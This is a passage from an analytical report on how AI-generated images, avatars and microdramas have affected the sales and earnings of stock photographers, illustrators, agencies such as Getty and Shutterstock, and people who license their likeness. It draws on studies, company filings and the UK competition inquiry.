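| Images sold, made without AI | −0.379 | −32% |
| Share of new images sold, all | −0.048 | −4.8 percentage points |
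| Share of new images sold, made without AI | −0.056 | −5.6 percentage points |

Sales of pictures made without AI fell faster than their supply, so each one sold less well on average. Goldberg and Lam take this as strong evidence that buyers were choosing AI pictures instead. If contributors had merely lost interest in the platform, the pictures they still uploaded should have sold at least as well as before. Buyers could tell the two kinds apart because the platform requires a label on anything made with AI and suspends contributors who leave it off.

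The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Goldberg and Lam added one to every count before taking logarithms, because some markets had months with no sales. Adding one distorts the percentages in markets that average eight sales a month. When they used a method that avoids this problem, they estimated that non-AI sales fell by 41%. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026), the abstract of a talk on what appears to be the same study, gives a revised estimate of 28%. The smallest declines came from a check for buyers moving between markets, which compared the open markets with the branded ones least like them. The labels on that table do not line up with its columns, but if they follow the order of the main results, non-AI sales fell by about 15% and the share sold by less than one percentage point.

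The growth in total sales is even less certain. The researchers knew whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in its first month. Under a more realistic spread of sale dates, total sales rose by 13% rather than 48%, while the fall in non-AI sales changed little, to 34%. If the platform is Adobe's, the gain may not have lasted either. MarketBeat reports that Adobe told investors in March 2026 that its standalone stock business was shrinking faster than it had expected.

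The weaker contributors probably left, because the average quality of non-AI uploads rose slightly, by a measure that predicts from a picture's features how likely it is to sell. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg says in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Sales also became more concentrated among the remaining contributors who worked without AI.

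Some contributors moved into unusual subjects, which may have made sense. Non-AI sales fell by 23% in the smaller markets, compared with 38% in the larger ones, even though competition grew more in the smaller markets, where the number of new images rose by 163% against 85% in the larger ones.

### A price that could not fall

The platform charges the same for every image, whether a person or an AI made it, and did not change that when AI images arrived. A buyer on a plan costing $30 a month for ten images pays $3 for each, and the contributor receives 33% of that, or $0.99. In a market with flexible prices, a large supply of cheap pictures would lower the price. Here the price is fixed, so the damage appears in the number of pictures sold and in contributors' earnings.

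A small studio that uploads 1,000 new pictures a month would sell 240 of them at the old rate of 24%. If each sells once, the studio would earn $237.60. When the share that sells drops by 5.6 points, the studio would sell 184 and earn $182.16, which is 23% less, even though its pictures are no worse and their price is the same. It would have to upload about 1,300 pictures a month to earn what it did before.

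The fall in sales is likely to hurt the people in the pictures more than the studio. Suppose the studio spends $130 a month on everything except models. The most it can pay models without losing money has dropped from $107.60 to $52.16, more than half, although its sales fell by less than a quarter.

The fee ceiling accounts for the production costs a buyer saves by using a synthetic performer. On this platform, AI images cost the same as other images, so buyers save nothing by choosing them. The ceiling there depends mostly on the extra revenue a real person brings, plus any legal risk a signed release removes. Buyers still switched to AI images in large numbers, so many of them cannot have valued either very much.

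Some of the switching may have had little to do with preference, though. Buyers scroll through search results, and a page full of AI pictures leaves less room for others. The same problem seems to have affected book buyers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that AI titles reduced what each book earned through volume alone, not by competing on quality.

Goldberg and Lam doubt that photographers would benefit if the platform priced AI pictures separately from other pictures. They argue that a lower price for AI pictures would make them more attractive to buyers, while a higher one would reward people for generating more of them. They had no price changes to study, so they could not test this argument.

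### Pictures of people

Pictures of people cost more to produce than pictures of coffee cups because models have to be paid, so AI saves more money on them. Goldberg and Lam therefore split the open markets into those made up mainly of pictures of people and the rest.

| Effect from the seventh month | Mainly people | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +145% | +87% |
| New images made without AI | −17% | −23% |
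| Contributors posting work made without AI | −20% | −24% |
| Images sold, all | +59% | +33% |
| Images sold, made without AI | −32% | −31% |
| Share of new non-AI images sold | −6.8 points | −4.0 points |

Contributors working without AI fared better where the pictures show people. Fewer of them left, and their uploads fell less, although the difference in uploads is only weakly significant. Goldberg and Lam see this as a sign that people and AI can share a market.

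Non-AI sales, however, fell by about the same proportion in both groups, and the small difference could easily be chance. Because photographers of people kept uploading while their sales dropped, their new pictures were less likely to sell than new pictures of anything else. They stayed in the market longer, but the data contain no evidence that staying was profitable.

### Whether the model release explains it

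Goldberg and Lam think the model release let photographers of people stay in the market. The platform asks for a release for any picture that shows a recognisable person. A photographer can get one from a model, but an AI user whose invented face resembles somebody may have nobody to ask. The release would then act as a barrier to images of synthetic people and help photographers set their work apart.

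AI users were quicker to enter the markets for pictures of people, which is the opposite of what this would predict. New images in those markets rose by 145%, and almost all the additional ones were AI pictures.

Adobe's rules may explain why the barrier was so low, if Adobe Stock is the platform. In December 2022 Hayward (2022), an Adobe employee answering contributors' questions, explained that an AI image needed a model release only if the prompt drew on a real person. For an invented person, the contributor had to submit a property release, the form that agencies normally use for things like recognisable buildings. On 20 July 2023, about when the big inflow in the study begins, Hayward (2023) announced in *Two updates for submitting generative AI content* that contributors could tick a box declaring the person fictional instead of submitting that release. They could also file photorealistic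 AI images as photos rather than illustrations. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, still work this way.

So a photographer has to find a model, agree terms and obtain a signature, while someone who generates a face only ticks a box. Because the release adds only to the cost of licensing a real person, it lowers the fee ceiling, whereas a charge on synthetic performers would raise it. The release could still raise the ceiling if buyers would pay for proof that the person in the picture had agreed to be there. If many buyers would, non-AI sales should have held up better for pictures of people than for pictures of objects such as coffee cups.

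A more obvious explanation is that early generators had trouble with human bodies. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) lists missing, extra and merged fingers among the common faults. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) made more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. Most of those tools were current while Goldberg and Lam were collecting data. They also found that the quality of new images improved less in markets for images of people than in other markets.

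The faults probably made AI pictures of people more work to sell, since contributors were advising each other to inspect images at 200% or 300% zoom before submitting them. But if buyers had been rejecting these pictures because of the hands, photographers' sales of pictures of people should have fallen less than their other sales, and they did not. The model release explanation has the same problem.

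Contributors' costs may explain more than buyers' tastes do. A studio that has already booked its models, or has a year's worth of finished shoots to upload, may carry on for a while after sales drop. The timing fits this reading, because the gap opened before AI pictures arrived in large numbers. In the six months after the announcement, non-AI uploads fell by 10% in the markets for pictures of people and by 18% in the others.

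The gap may also have little to do with AI. The calculation Goldberg and Lam describe compares both groups with the same branded markets and does not check whether pictures of people were doing better across the whole platform. A general recovery in demand for photographs of people would look the same in their results. The evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but it gives an unknown model little reason to count on the release.

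### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Artists who draw faced the same competition from AI at about the same time, but comic artists had a protection that the stock contributors lacked. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a Japanese-run platform for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022, Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at that style. By November, AI pictures made up 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

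The difference arose because the generator gave a slightly different result each time it was given the same prompt, so a guitarist's shirt might have different buttons from one picture to the next. That does no harm in a single illustration, but it ruins a comic, where the character has to look the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues could therefore use comic artists as the comparison group, much as the stock study used brand names.

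After the launch, illustrators posted 10.1% less than expected, based on how much comic artists posted. The drop was 14.3% among illustrators whose posts mostly linked to places where they sold their work, and about 15% among the most prolific 1%, while the least active half posted slightly more. The artists were reacting mostly to newcomers. Fewer than one in 200 established artists switched to AI, and new illustrators who used it posted about 15 pictures a month each, compared with 1.6 for established ones.

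Pixiv's artists also lost some of their audience. Bookmarks, which users add to save a picture to their collection, fell by roughly 30% per illustration. Illustrations of the characters that AI users copied most, such as those from the game *Genshin Impact*, tended to lose more. The same pattern in the number of posts is weaker and could be chance. The artists use attention to sell subscriptions and books, so losing bookmarks probably reduces their income, but Kim and colleagues had no data on this.

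None of this involves faces, but the comic artists' advantage has a close parallel in advertising. A company that wants one picture of someone sleeping can use any face, while a company planning a year of advertisements needs the same person every time. Unlike an image generator, a real model could offer that consistency in 2022.

### What the dates imply

Both studies cover an early stage in the growth of AI pictures. The Pixiv data stop in March 2023, six months after NovelAI's launch, and the stock data run into 2024. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who found 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023 and 313 million in April 2025, when there were 342 million other images. Adobe disputes the proportion.

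The pictures have also improved, though test results differ on how far. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from Midjourney pictures chosen to be difficult, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which used portraits from two newer generators, young adults were right about 85% of the time. That figure probably overstates how often a customer would notice, because people who know that some pictures are fake look harder than someone glancing at a brochure. A buyer on a stock site has already read the label, so the picture only has to be good enough to use, and it may be even if careful viewers can tell that the face is artificial.

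Photographers of people may have stayed in the market because AI generators drew hands badly, or because they still had finished shoots to work through. The first advantage has mostly gone, and the shoots will have run out. Comic artists are also less protected, because newer generators can keep a character consistent across a series of pictures. The estimated fall of about a third in non-AI sales is therefore more likely too low than too high for 2026, at least for ordinary pictures of people nobody recognises.

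The platforms' own rules could have the opposite effect. In May 2025 Adobe began limiting how many images a contributor could upload, based partly on how well their earlier images had sold. Pixiv had tightened its rules on AI work in May 2023. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that about 4% fewer human artists joined Pixiv in the first months of 2023 than a year earlier, and that the number of new artists recovered once the stricter rules were in force.

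## How Getty Images and Shutterstock fared against image generators

On the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, prices stayed fixed and sales of pictures made without AI fell by about a third. Getty Images and Shutterstock, which compete with Adobe Stock, are listed companies and have had to report their results to investors. Those results run well into 2026 and give some idea of what happened to prices as well as sales. Both companies license editorial as well as stock content, and image generators should threaten generic stock pictures more than editorial ones.

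### Fewer downloads at a steady price

The best evidence for the years before 2025 comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated Getty's plan to buy Shutterstock. The CMA's final report, *Anticipated Acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), uses the companies' own sales data from 2018 to 2024. Stock revenue and downloads had been falling at both companies since at least 2023, and faster at Shutterstock. The CMA removed the exact percentages from the published version because they are commercially sensitive.

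Shutterstock publishes more detail than Getty, but its figures from before 2025 can't be compared directly with later ones. It bought Envato, another supplier of stock content, in July 2024 and began counting Envato's customers in 2025. As a result, reported paid downloads jumped from 33.0 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 120.9 million in the next, and subscribers from 459,000 to 1,079,000.

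The table therefore starts in 2025 and compares matching quarters. The figures up to June 2026 come from Shutterstock (2026). Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Revenue for the third quarter of 2025 is estimated from the percentage changes in that summary. Shutterstock no longer publishes revenue per download, so the table shows content revenue divided by paid downloads.

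| | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content revenue | $202.9m | $178.1m | $199.8m | $165.7m | about $195m | $158.1m |
| Paid downloads | 120.9m | 104.1m | 112.6m | 98.7m | 111.7m | 90.9m |
| Content revenue per download | $1.68 | $1.71 | $1.77 | $1.68 | about $1.75 | $1.74 |
| Subscribers | 1,079,000 | 993,000 | 1,073,000 | 951,000 | 1,060,000 | 890,000 |
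| Data, distribution and services revenue | $39.7m | $21.0m | $67.2m | $56.1m | about $65m | $15.8m |

Revenue per download stayed between $1.68 and $1.77 throughout. In the first nine months of 2026, downloads were 15% lower than in the same period of 2025 and content revenue was 16% lower, so nearly all the lost revenue came from customers downloading less. The year-on-year decline in content revenue has also sped up, from 5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Shutterstock shares rise 2% as third quarter results top expectations* (2025), to 19% in the third quarter of 2026.

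Revenue per download is only a rough guide to price. Subscribers pay every month whether or not they use their allowance, so revenue per download rises when they download less, even if prices stay the same. Revenue per subscriber supports the same conclusion, though, rising from about $101 in the second quarter of 2025 to $105 a year later. Some of that rise may have come from customers on cheap plans leaving, but Shutterstock does not appear to have cut its prices to compete with image generators.

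Customers without a subscription account for most of the loss. If all subscriber revenue belongs to the content business, the rest of that business's revenue fell 28% between those two quarters, from $92 million to $66 million, while subscriber revenue fell 8%. Shutterstock blamed weak "new customer acquisition". Its reported average revenue per customer rose from $266 to $292. However, the company calculates that average from total revenue, which includes sales of data to AI developers, so a large data deal raises it even if nobody pays more for a picture.

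Getty held up better. StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) reports second-quarter 2026 revenue of $229.1 million, including editorial pictures, down 2.5% from a year earlier. Craig Peters, Getty's chief executive, said that business from advertising agencies and from iStock, Getty's cheaper brand, was under pressure, while sales to large companies were growing.

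Image generators don't explain all of this. According to CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, Getty's managers said that generative AI had greatly reduced the number of visitors search engines send to iStock. People who never reach the site have not compared its pictures with generated ones. Shutterstock's shortage of new customers could have the same cause. Some customers had also moved to Adobe, whose stock business grew relative to the other two between 2023 and 2025. By March 2026, though, Adobe was telling investors that its stock business was shrinking too.

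### What customers were doing with AI pictures

The CMA hired a research agency to survey the two companies' British stock customers. Of those surveyed, 52% had personally used AI to generate images or video in the past year, and 46% of those users (roughly a quarter of all customers surveyed) had done so in place of stock content. Most did it only occasionally, and 18% of those who generated pictures did so at least once a week.

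Another result seems to contradict this, but it is a poor measure of what the companies had already lost. When the CMA asked customers what they would have done if their supplier had been unavailable, only 2% said they would have generated the content with AI, while more than 70% would have gone to another paid supplier. The question was about a supplier the customer had chosen to use, so it mostly covered jobs for which the customer had already chosen a stock picture over a generated one. It left out pictures that customers had generated instead of buying, and the survey missed anybody who had stopped buying altogether.

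Estimates from rival stock companies suggest that AI had replaced about 10% of stock content by the time of the inquiry. One of the companies reported that AI-generated items made up about 70% of its library but only 9% to 10% of its downloads between 2024 and 2025. On those figures, customers downloaded the average item made without AI about 20 times as often as the average AI item. Some of that gap may reflect age, because older pictures have had more time to rise in the search results. The company's figures also leave out pictures that customers generated for themselves elsewhere.

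AI also reduces demand from customers who still buy photographs. One large customer told the CMA that it uses AI to alter stock pictures it already has so that it can reuse them. An agency that once licensed four photographs of a woman at a desk, one for each season, can now license one and change the view from the window. The photographer loses three sales, and the model may lose three days' work.

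Large customers who had replaced some stock content with AI generally did so where authenticity or legal risk mattered less. One said its combined spending with Getty and Shutterstock had dropped by nearly half in three years. Almost none expected to stop buying stock content entirely.

Getty and Shutterstock had good reason to play up the threat from AI, because their merger could do less harm if they faced more competition. The CMA rejected their estimates, which were based on web traffic, as unreliable because they implied that OpenAI was already a bigger source of stock content than either company in 2023. In May 2026, the CMA concluded that both businesses were declining, though less sharply than the companies had argued. Shutterstock's content revenue then fell by 17% and 19% year on year in the next two quarters it reported, so the CMA may have been too optimistic.

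### What customers expected to use next

Three in five customers expected to use AI more to create content over the next two years, and 24% expected to use it considerably more. The most common reason was an expectation that its quality would improve. Between 58% and 59% said a lack of authenticity held them back, and between 34% and 49% were uncomfortable with models that may have been trained on people's work without consent. These are ranges because the CMA reported more than one figure for each barrier.

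Getty Images and Shutterstock both offer image generators built from licensed pictures and present them as legally safe, which could appeal to customers who care about consent. In the past year, 24% of Shutterstock's customers had used its AI tools, compared with 0% for Getty. Across both groups, 44% had used Adobe's. Adobe also has a stock library, so some of its popularity may come from concern about consent, but OpenAI, Google and Midjourney were also among the most used. Most of these customers chose their AI tools on other grounds, so there is little sign that buyers would pay extra for the proof of permission that a model release gives.

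### Why the inquiry cleared the merger for stock content

Judging by the market figures, the case against the merger looked strong. Getty and Shutterstock together had 60% to 70% of worldwide revenue from paid stock content, and Adobe had most of the rest. Each company was the most obvious replacement for the other: 39% of Getty's customers would have turned to Shutterstock's brands and only 12% to Adobe, while 44% of Shutterstock's would have turned to Getty's brands and only 15% to Adobe. After its initial investigation, the CMA still had concerns about stock content and referred the deal for an in-depth inquiry.

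The CMA changed its mind mostly because of a forecast. It judged that image generators already put "at least a moderate constraint" on Getty and Shutterstock and would compete much more strongly within a few years. It also expected AI to help Adobe and, to a lesser extent, the design platform Canva, because customers used their AI tools far more than Getty's. The CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) explains that generative AI had continued to develop during the inquiry. The clearance is therefore good evidence that an informed outsider expected generators to replace more stock pictures, but weaker evidence of how many they had already replaced.

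Seventeen contributors, mostly outside Britain, told the CMA's inquiry that a merged company would have more power over the people who supply its pictures. The CMA considered this only to the extent that it might hurt customers, because its legal duty is to consumers. A merged agency that kept its prices level but cut photographers' royalties could have passed that test, and those photographers would have had less money to pay models.

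### Editorial pictures and places on the touchline

The CMA reached the opposite conclusion about editorial content in the UK. Getty led that market by a wide margin, and the merged company would have had close to half or more. Only a few other suppliers offered a similar range, mainly the news agencies PA Media (which shares an owner with the photo agency Alamy), Associated Press and Reuters. The CMA concluded that losing Shutterstock as a competitor would probably reduce choice for newspapers and broadcasters, and could raise prices.

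The CMA counted AI-generated pictures as part of the market for stock content. In its conclusion on editorial content, it considered news agencies, small specialists, social media, staff photographers and freelancers as alternatives, but did not mention generated pictures. It did not show, in reaching that conclusion, that editors had tried AI pictures and rejected them.

Editorial pictures may hold their value because a newspaper reporting on a match needs a picture of that match. A generator can produce a convincing footballer celebrating a goal, but it cannot show who scored on Saturday. If so, pictures of particular people and events should keep their value while generic ones lose it. Editorial pictures might also hold their value because, according to the CMA's evidence, there are few suppliers and contracts limit who can take the pictures.

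The contracts matter most in sport and entertainment. Rival agencies told the CMA that event organisers reserve the best positions for Getty and Shutterstock photographers. The British Press Photographers' Association said that Getty had contracts with most Premier League clubs, and Shutterstock with the English Football League. Getty and Shutterstock replied that such deals did not stop others from covering events, and that anyone could easily acquire a photographer's skills and equipment. The CMA disagreed that entering the market was so easy, because a competitor also needs broad coverage and a way to distribute its pictures.

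The need for real pictures of real events is still a better explanation than exclusive contracts or the small number of suppliers for why customers have switched to AI for stock content but not for editorial photography. An exclusive contract keeps other photographers off the touchline, but a generator doesn't need a place there. If editors accepted generated pictures of matches, the contracts would be worth much less. Having few suppliers doesn't keep generators out either, since Getty and Shutterstock had an even larger share of stock content worldwide and their customers still switched to AI.

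However, editors need more than a picture of the real event. People at a match post plenty of genuine photographs on social media, but the CMA found that editors use them only in limited circumstances, such as breaking news, because of concerns about authenticity, quality and publication rights. Editors also pay agencies to vouch for pictures, and a synthetic performer who resembles nobody cannot meet that need.

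The price of editorial pictures also depends heavily on how many agencies supply them. One competitor told the CMA that price competition between Getty and Shutterstock had driven prices down throughout the editorial market. A picture that AI can't replace can still be cheap if three agencies photographed the same event. The growth Peters described among large customers is consistent with editorial pictures holding up, but those customers also buy stock content, and long contracts could have protected income from them for a while.

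The people in the pictures have no right to any of this money. Editorial photographers don't need a model release, and the right of publicity doesn't help because Britain has no such right and the American one exempts news. A newspaper may buy a photograph because a particular footballer is in it, but it pays the agency, which pays the photographer. The footballer's club can negotiate over which photographers stand on the touchline, and the player may benefit indirectly through wages. Some of Shutterstock's celebrity pictures came from paparazzi who photographed people without their knowledge or consent.

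### The merger and the bankruptcy

The CMA allowed the merger on condition that Shutterstock sold its whole editorial business, but Getty ended the merger agreement in July 2026. According to the CMA, the two companies had offered the sale themselves at the end of the first phase, and it was at an advanced stage. They had expected the merger to save $150 million to $200 million a year, mainly in stock content, and the sale would have left most of those savings intact.

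Getty filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*, reports that the company had about $1.46 billion of debt and a plan agreed with its lenders to cut that by more than $500 million. The Getty family and an investment arm of Koch would own the whole company. Getty Images (2026) said in *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* that they would invest up to $533 million. Getty has asked the court to let it keep paying photographers and other contributors as normal, and a hearing on the plan is due on 14 December.

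Getty's bankruptcy is weaker evidence of falling demand for pictures than it might seem. Two of its loans, at interest rates of 11.25% and 14%, together cost about $98 million a year, and CFi.CN reports that ending the merger cost more than $100 million. With much less debt, Getty might have coped with falling iStock sales. The company still sells a lot of pictures, and its new owners are investing in it, but photographers who rely on iStock have less reason for optimism.

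### Selling pictures to train generators

Stock agencies have also found new customers among the companies that build image generators. These companies pay to license large sets of pictures, with their captions and other metadata, to train their models. The CMA found that such deals brought in material revenue at both Getty and Shutterstock, although at Getty it was fairly small relative to total revenue.

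Shutterstock reports its income from training data as part of a category called data, distribution and services. The category also covers advertising and studio production, so its revenue is an upper limit on what the company earns from training data. In the third quarter of 2025, content revenue, which includes picture sales, fell by about $10 million from a year earlier, but revenue from the data category rose by about $20 million and total revenue grew by 4%. Shutterstock (2026) reported record revenue for 2025 and attributed the growth to the data category.

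In the first nine months of 2026, content revenue was about $96 million lower than a year earlier, and revenue in the data category was about $79 million lower. In the third quarter, data revenue fell by 76%. The company warns that this revenue varies from quarter to quarter depending on when it delivers the licensed metadata. One bad quarter may therefore mean little, but timing alone is a weaker explanation for three consecutive quarters below the year before.

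AI developers told the CMA that the two companies were important suppliers of training data, including on a continuing basis. But the CMA did not find convincing evidence that rival AI companies needed continued access to it. If developers can do without this data, agencies can't charge much for it, and an agency that refuses to sell loses the fee and may do little to slow the generators.

It is difficult to tell how much of this reaches contributors. Shutterstock's accounts show that it owed them $98.3 million in royalties at the end of June 2026, but do not separate training from ordinary sales. As a rough estimate, if all $56.1 million of the data category in that quarter came from training, and Shutterstock passed on 33%, the rate Adobe pays on picture sales, contributors would receive $18.5 million. Getty and Shutterstock have more than 1.5 million contributors between them. If half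 of those supplied Shutterstock, an equal split would give each about $25 for the quarter.

The split would not be equal, and a studio with 50,000 pictures in the training set might receive a useful sum. It would still be worse off than the year before, when both the data category and picture sales were larger. At the same 33%, the combined fall in the two would have cost contributors about $15 million in that quarter.

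A person who models for a stock photo normally has an agreement with the photographer, so a payment for AI training reaches the photographer first. A model who signed a release years ago for a flat fee would receive none of it unless that agreement promised a share.

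## What ordinary people earn from avatars and AI microdramas

An avatar library is a catalogue of digital replicas of real people, which a software company lets its customers use as presenters. People who join one agree to appear in videos that nobody has written yet, whereas a model who signs a release for a stock photo has at least seen the pose.

### How an avatar library works

The company spends about half a day filming an actor in front of a green screen as they read from a teleprompter and act out a range of emotions, according to AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025). It uses the footage to train software that can reproduce the actor's face and gestures. A customer then picks a face, a language and a tone, types a script, and gets back a video of the actor speaking it, without any further involvement from the actor.

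Customers pay for the software but nothing extra for the face. Synthesia, a London company and one of the largest avatar companies, offered a free basic version in 2025 and a professional one for a few hundred euros. TikTok gives its advertisers avatars for free and describes them as "much like stock photos", according to 404 Media.

Most Synthesia videos are for staff training and internal announcements (Fortune, 2025), and almost any pleasant presenter will do for those. Stock actors also compete with the customers themselves. In one year, 150,000 Synthesia users made avatars of themselves, while the library held about 250 stock avatars. A finance director can now use her own avatar to explain the expenses policy to staff who know her, and pay no licence fee. The avatar counts don't show which kind appears in more videos, and customers still often choose stock ones.

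### One fee for a fixed term

Synthesia's actors license their likeness for three years for a flat fee, according to FirstMark, one of its investors. The British actor and model Connor Yeates got €4,600 for three years, or about €1,530 a year. Adam Coy, an actor and director in New York, got $1,000 (€885) from a company called MCM for one year's use of his face and voice. According to AFP, people can earn up to a few thousand euros, depending on the length of the contract and how well known they are.

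TikTok has often paid people less than $1,000 for their avatars, with no royalties, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI avatars reshape ad production with low costs and high reach*. Scott Jacqmein, a 52-year-old actor in Dallas, received $750 and a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Snow's *People are selling their ‘likeness’ to be in generative AI commercials*, an agency told him the avatar would be used for advertising on TikTok for a year.

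These fees are not low for half a day's work. EMARKETER puts the pay for an ordinary commercial at $300 to $1,000 for nonunion actors and $2,500 or more for union actors. But that pays for one advertisement, while an avatar can appear in any number of them. If a thousand advertisers had used Jacqmein's avatar, the fee would have come to 75 cents per advertiser.

An actor who held shares in the company could gain from heavy use of their avatar. Synthesia has created a pool of its own shares worth $1 million for some of its actors. Divided equally among 240 avatars, the pool would come to about $4,200 each, about the same as Yeates's fee. But Synthesia intends it for the actors who matter most to the platform, so a few should get more and most will get nothing. The shares may have risen a lot in value since, because investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026 (Voica, 2026, *Synthesia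 raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation*).

### Adam Coy, Simon Lee and the scripts nobody showed them

Coy signed in October 2024. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and warned of disasters. The contract allowed this because it ruled out only pornography and anything connected with alcohol or tobacco. Coy found the videos "surreal", but told AFP that the fee was "decent money for little work".

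Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, fared worse. His avatar appeared on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes as a gynaecologist or a surgeon, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. Lee called it a scam, but his contract kept him from getting the videos taken down. Yeates, who was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed, discovered that his avatar had promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup.

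Reporters look for people with regrets, so these cases can't show how often an avatar embarrasses somebody, though AFP counts "scores" of people with similar complaints. The cases do show that the actor bears the harm when it happens. The customer who writes the script benefits from the video and the library keeps a customer, while the actor has already received the whole fee and has to explain the video to friends and casting directors. Jacqmein hears once or twice a week from people who think they have seen him in an advertisement, according to *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (2025), a *New York Times* story by Sapna Maheshwari. One advertisement had him speaking fluent Spanish, which he doesn't speak.

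Under a flat fee, an actor can also lose money if their avatar is used heavily. Suppose, with invented figures, that one video in a hundred is bad enough to cost the actor $300 in lost work, an average of $3 per video. An actor paid $1,000 would come out $400 ahead if the avatar appeared in 200 videos, but $500 behind if it appeared in 500. A payment of $3 per video would cover the average loss at any level of use, but the actor would still be unable to stop a particular video.

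Only a right of refusal does that, but a library has reason to resist it. Customers come for speed, and an actor who insisted on reading every script would be slower to use than other avatars. A list of forbidden subjects is much less of a burden on the library, but Coy's didn't help because its drafters hadn't thought to include prophecies.

The library's concern for its reputation gives its actors some protection. Synthesia sells to most of America's largest companies, which wouldn't want their safety trainer to turn up in propaganda. It told AFP that a gap in its moderation had let the Traoré videos through and that it had since introduced new procedures. Platforms with less reputation at stake are laxer, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on one of them to say outrageous things.

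A time limit on a license offers only partial protection, because it can stop customers from making new videos but leave the old ones online. Limits on where an avatar may be used can fail too. TikTok's avatars were meant for TikTok, but EMARKETER notes that they have turned up on Facebook and YouTube.

### Faces for AI microdramas

Microdramas are serials made for phones, with dozens of episodes that each last a few minutes. According to The Standard's *Action without actors*, about 128,000 were released in China in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 95% of them were generated or heavily produced with AI. Tang (2026) puts the cost of a 60-episode series at 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with real actors and as little as 200,000 yuan with AI, in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*.

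Producers who want a real person's face for an AI series can go through a casting agent or use one of the licensing platforms that appeared in the spring of 2026. The person uploads photographs, proves their identity and sets a price, without filming or acting. Camille Yan, the marketing chief of a Shenzhen platform called ActID, said in The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces* that AI dramas "don't require acting ability anyway".

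Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress with credits and a production company behind her, received an offer of 500 yuan for a year, which she calculated as a little over one yuan a day. The prices in the table come from Tang, except for ActID's, which The Next Web reports, and the price of a single short video, which comes from Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026).

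| What the producer gets | Fee | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's face | 500 yuan ($74) | AI dramas for one year |
| An unknown person's face | 500–1,500 yuan | One project, non-exclusive |
| A minor actor's or influencer's face | 3,000–5,000 yuan | One project, non-exclusive |
| Fifty faces in bulk | 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each | One drama, with perpetual rights |
| A face from ActID's catalogue | 99–500 yuan an episode | By the episode |
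| An ordinary person's face | About 100 yuan | One short video |

A non-exclusive licence lets the person license the same face to others, so the producer doesn't get the exclusivity that Haelan paid baseball players for. Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai, warns that established actors lose real roles with every licence they sign.

The platforms give people more say than Coy had. According to Sixth Tone, some let users rule out villain roles, death scenes or romance, and a user has 24 hours to accept each request before the platform releases the pictures. Dai, who dealt directly with a director, got a standard contract and was refused when she asked to discuss its terms further.

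Few people receive any offers. By July, about 800 people had registered with ActID and 300 of them had agreed to license their faces, but two productions had licensed only about ten of those 300. Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin who joined in May, told Sixth Tone in October that no studio had asked for her. The head of AI production at a film company said that buyers mainly want celebrities and people already known from short dramas.

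Even steady licence sales would not add up to a wage. The platforms Sixth Tone describes keep about 30%, so a 1,000-yuan licence leaves the seller about 700 yuan. Zhang Xiaolei, an actor who The Standard says went home to farm, was earning 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month in 2024. Matching the lower figure would take about 29 licences a month.

AI drama is also cheaper than live action outside China. Dashverse, an Indian company that supplies TikTok and the microdrama app ReelShort, told TheWrap that it can make an hour of AI drama for $20,000, while live-action budgets run to $150,000 (*AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real — and Thriving Under Our Noses*). American live-action producers can hire union actors under a SAG-AFTRA agreement for low-budget vertical dramas, which Patton (2026) says has made it easier to hire them (*How SAG-AFTRA Is Dragging Hollywood Into the Vertical Microdrama Boom*).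 Some American actors already suffer harm to their reputation without having sold a licence. Tess Dinerstein, who does not film nude scenes, found an advertisement for a series that cut from an ordinary scene to what looked like explicit footage of her, according to IBTimes UK's *Actors Alarmed After AI Ads Show Them In Sexual Scenes*. The clips that actors complain about may be made with AI or ordinary editing.

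### What an unknown face is worth to each kind of buyer

Most AI microdramas use wholly invented faces, a director told Rest of World, according to The Next Web. An unknown person's face adds no value through recognition, and China doesn't charge for using a synthetic performer. Producers therefore have reason to license an unknown person's face only if production savings or lower legal risk cover the fee.

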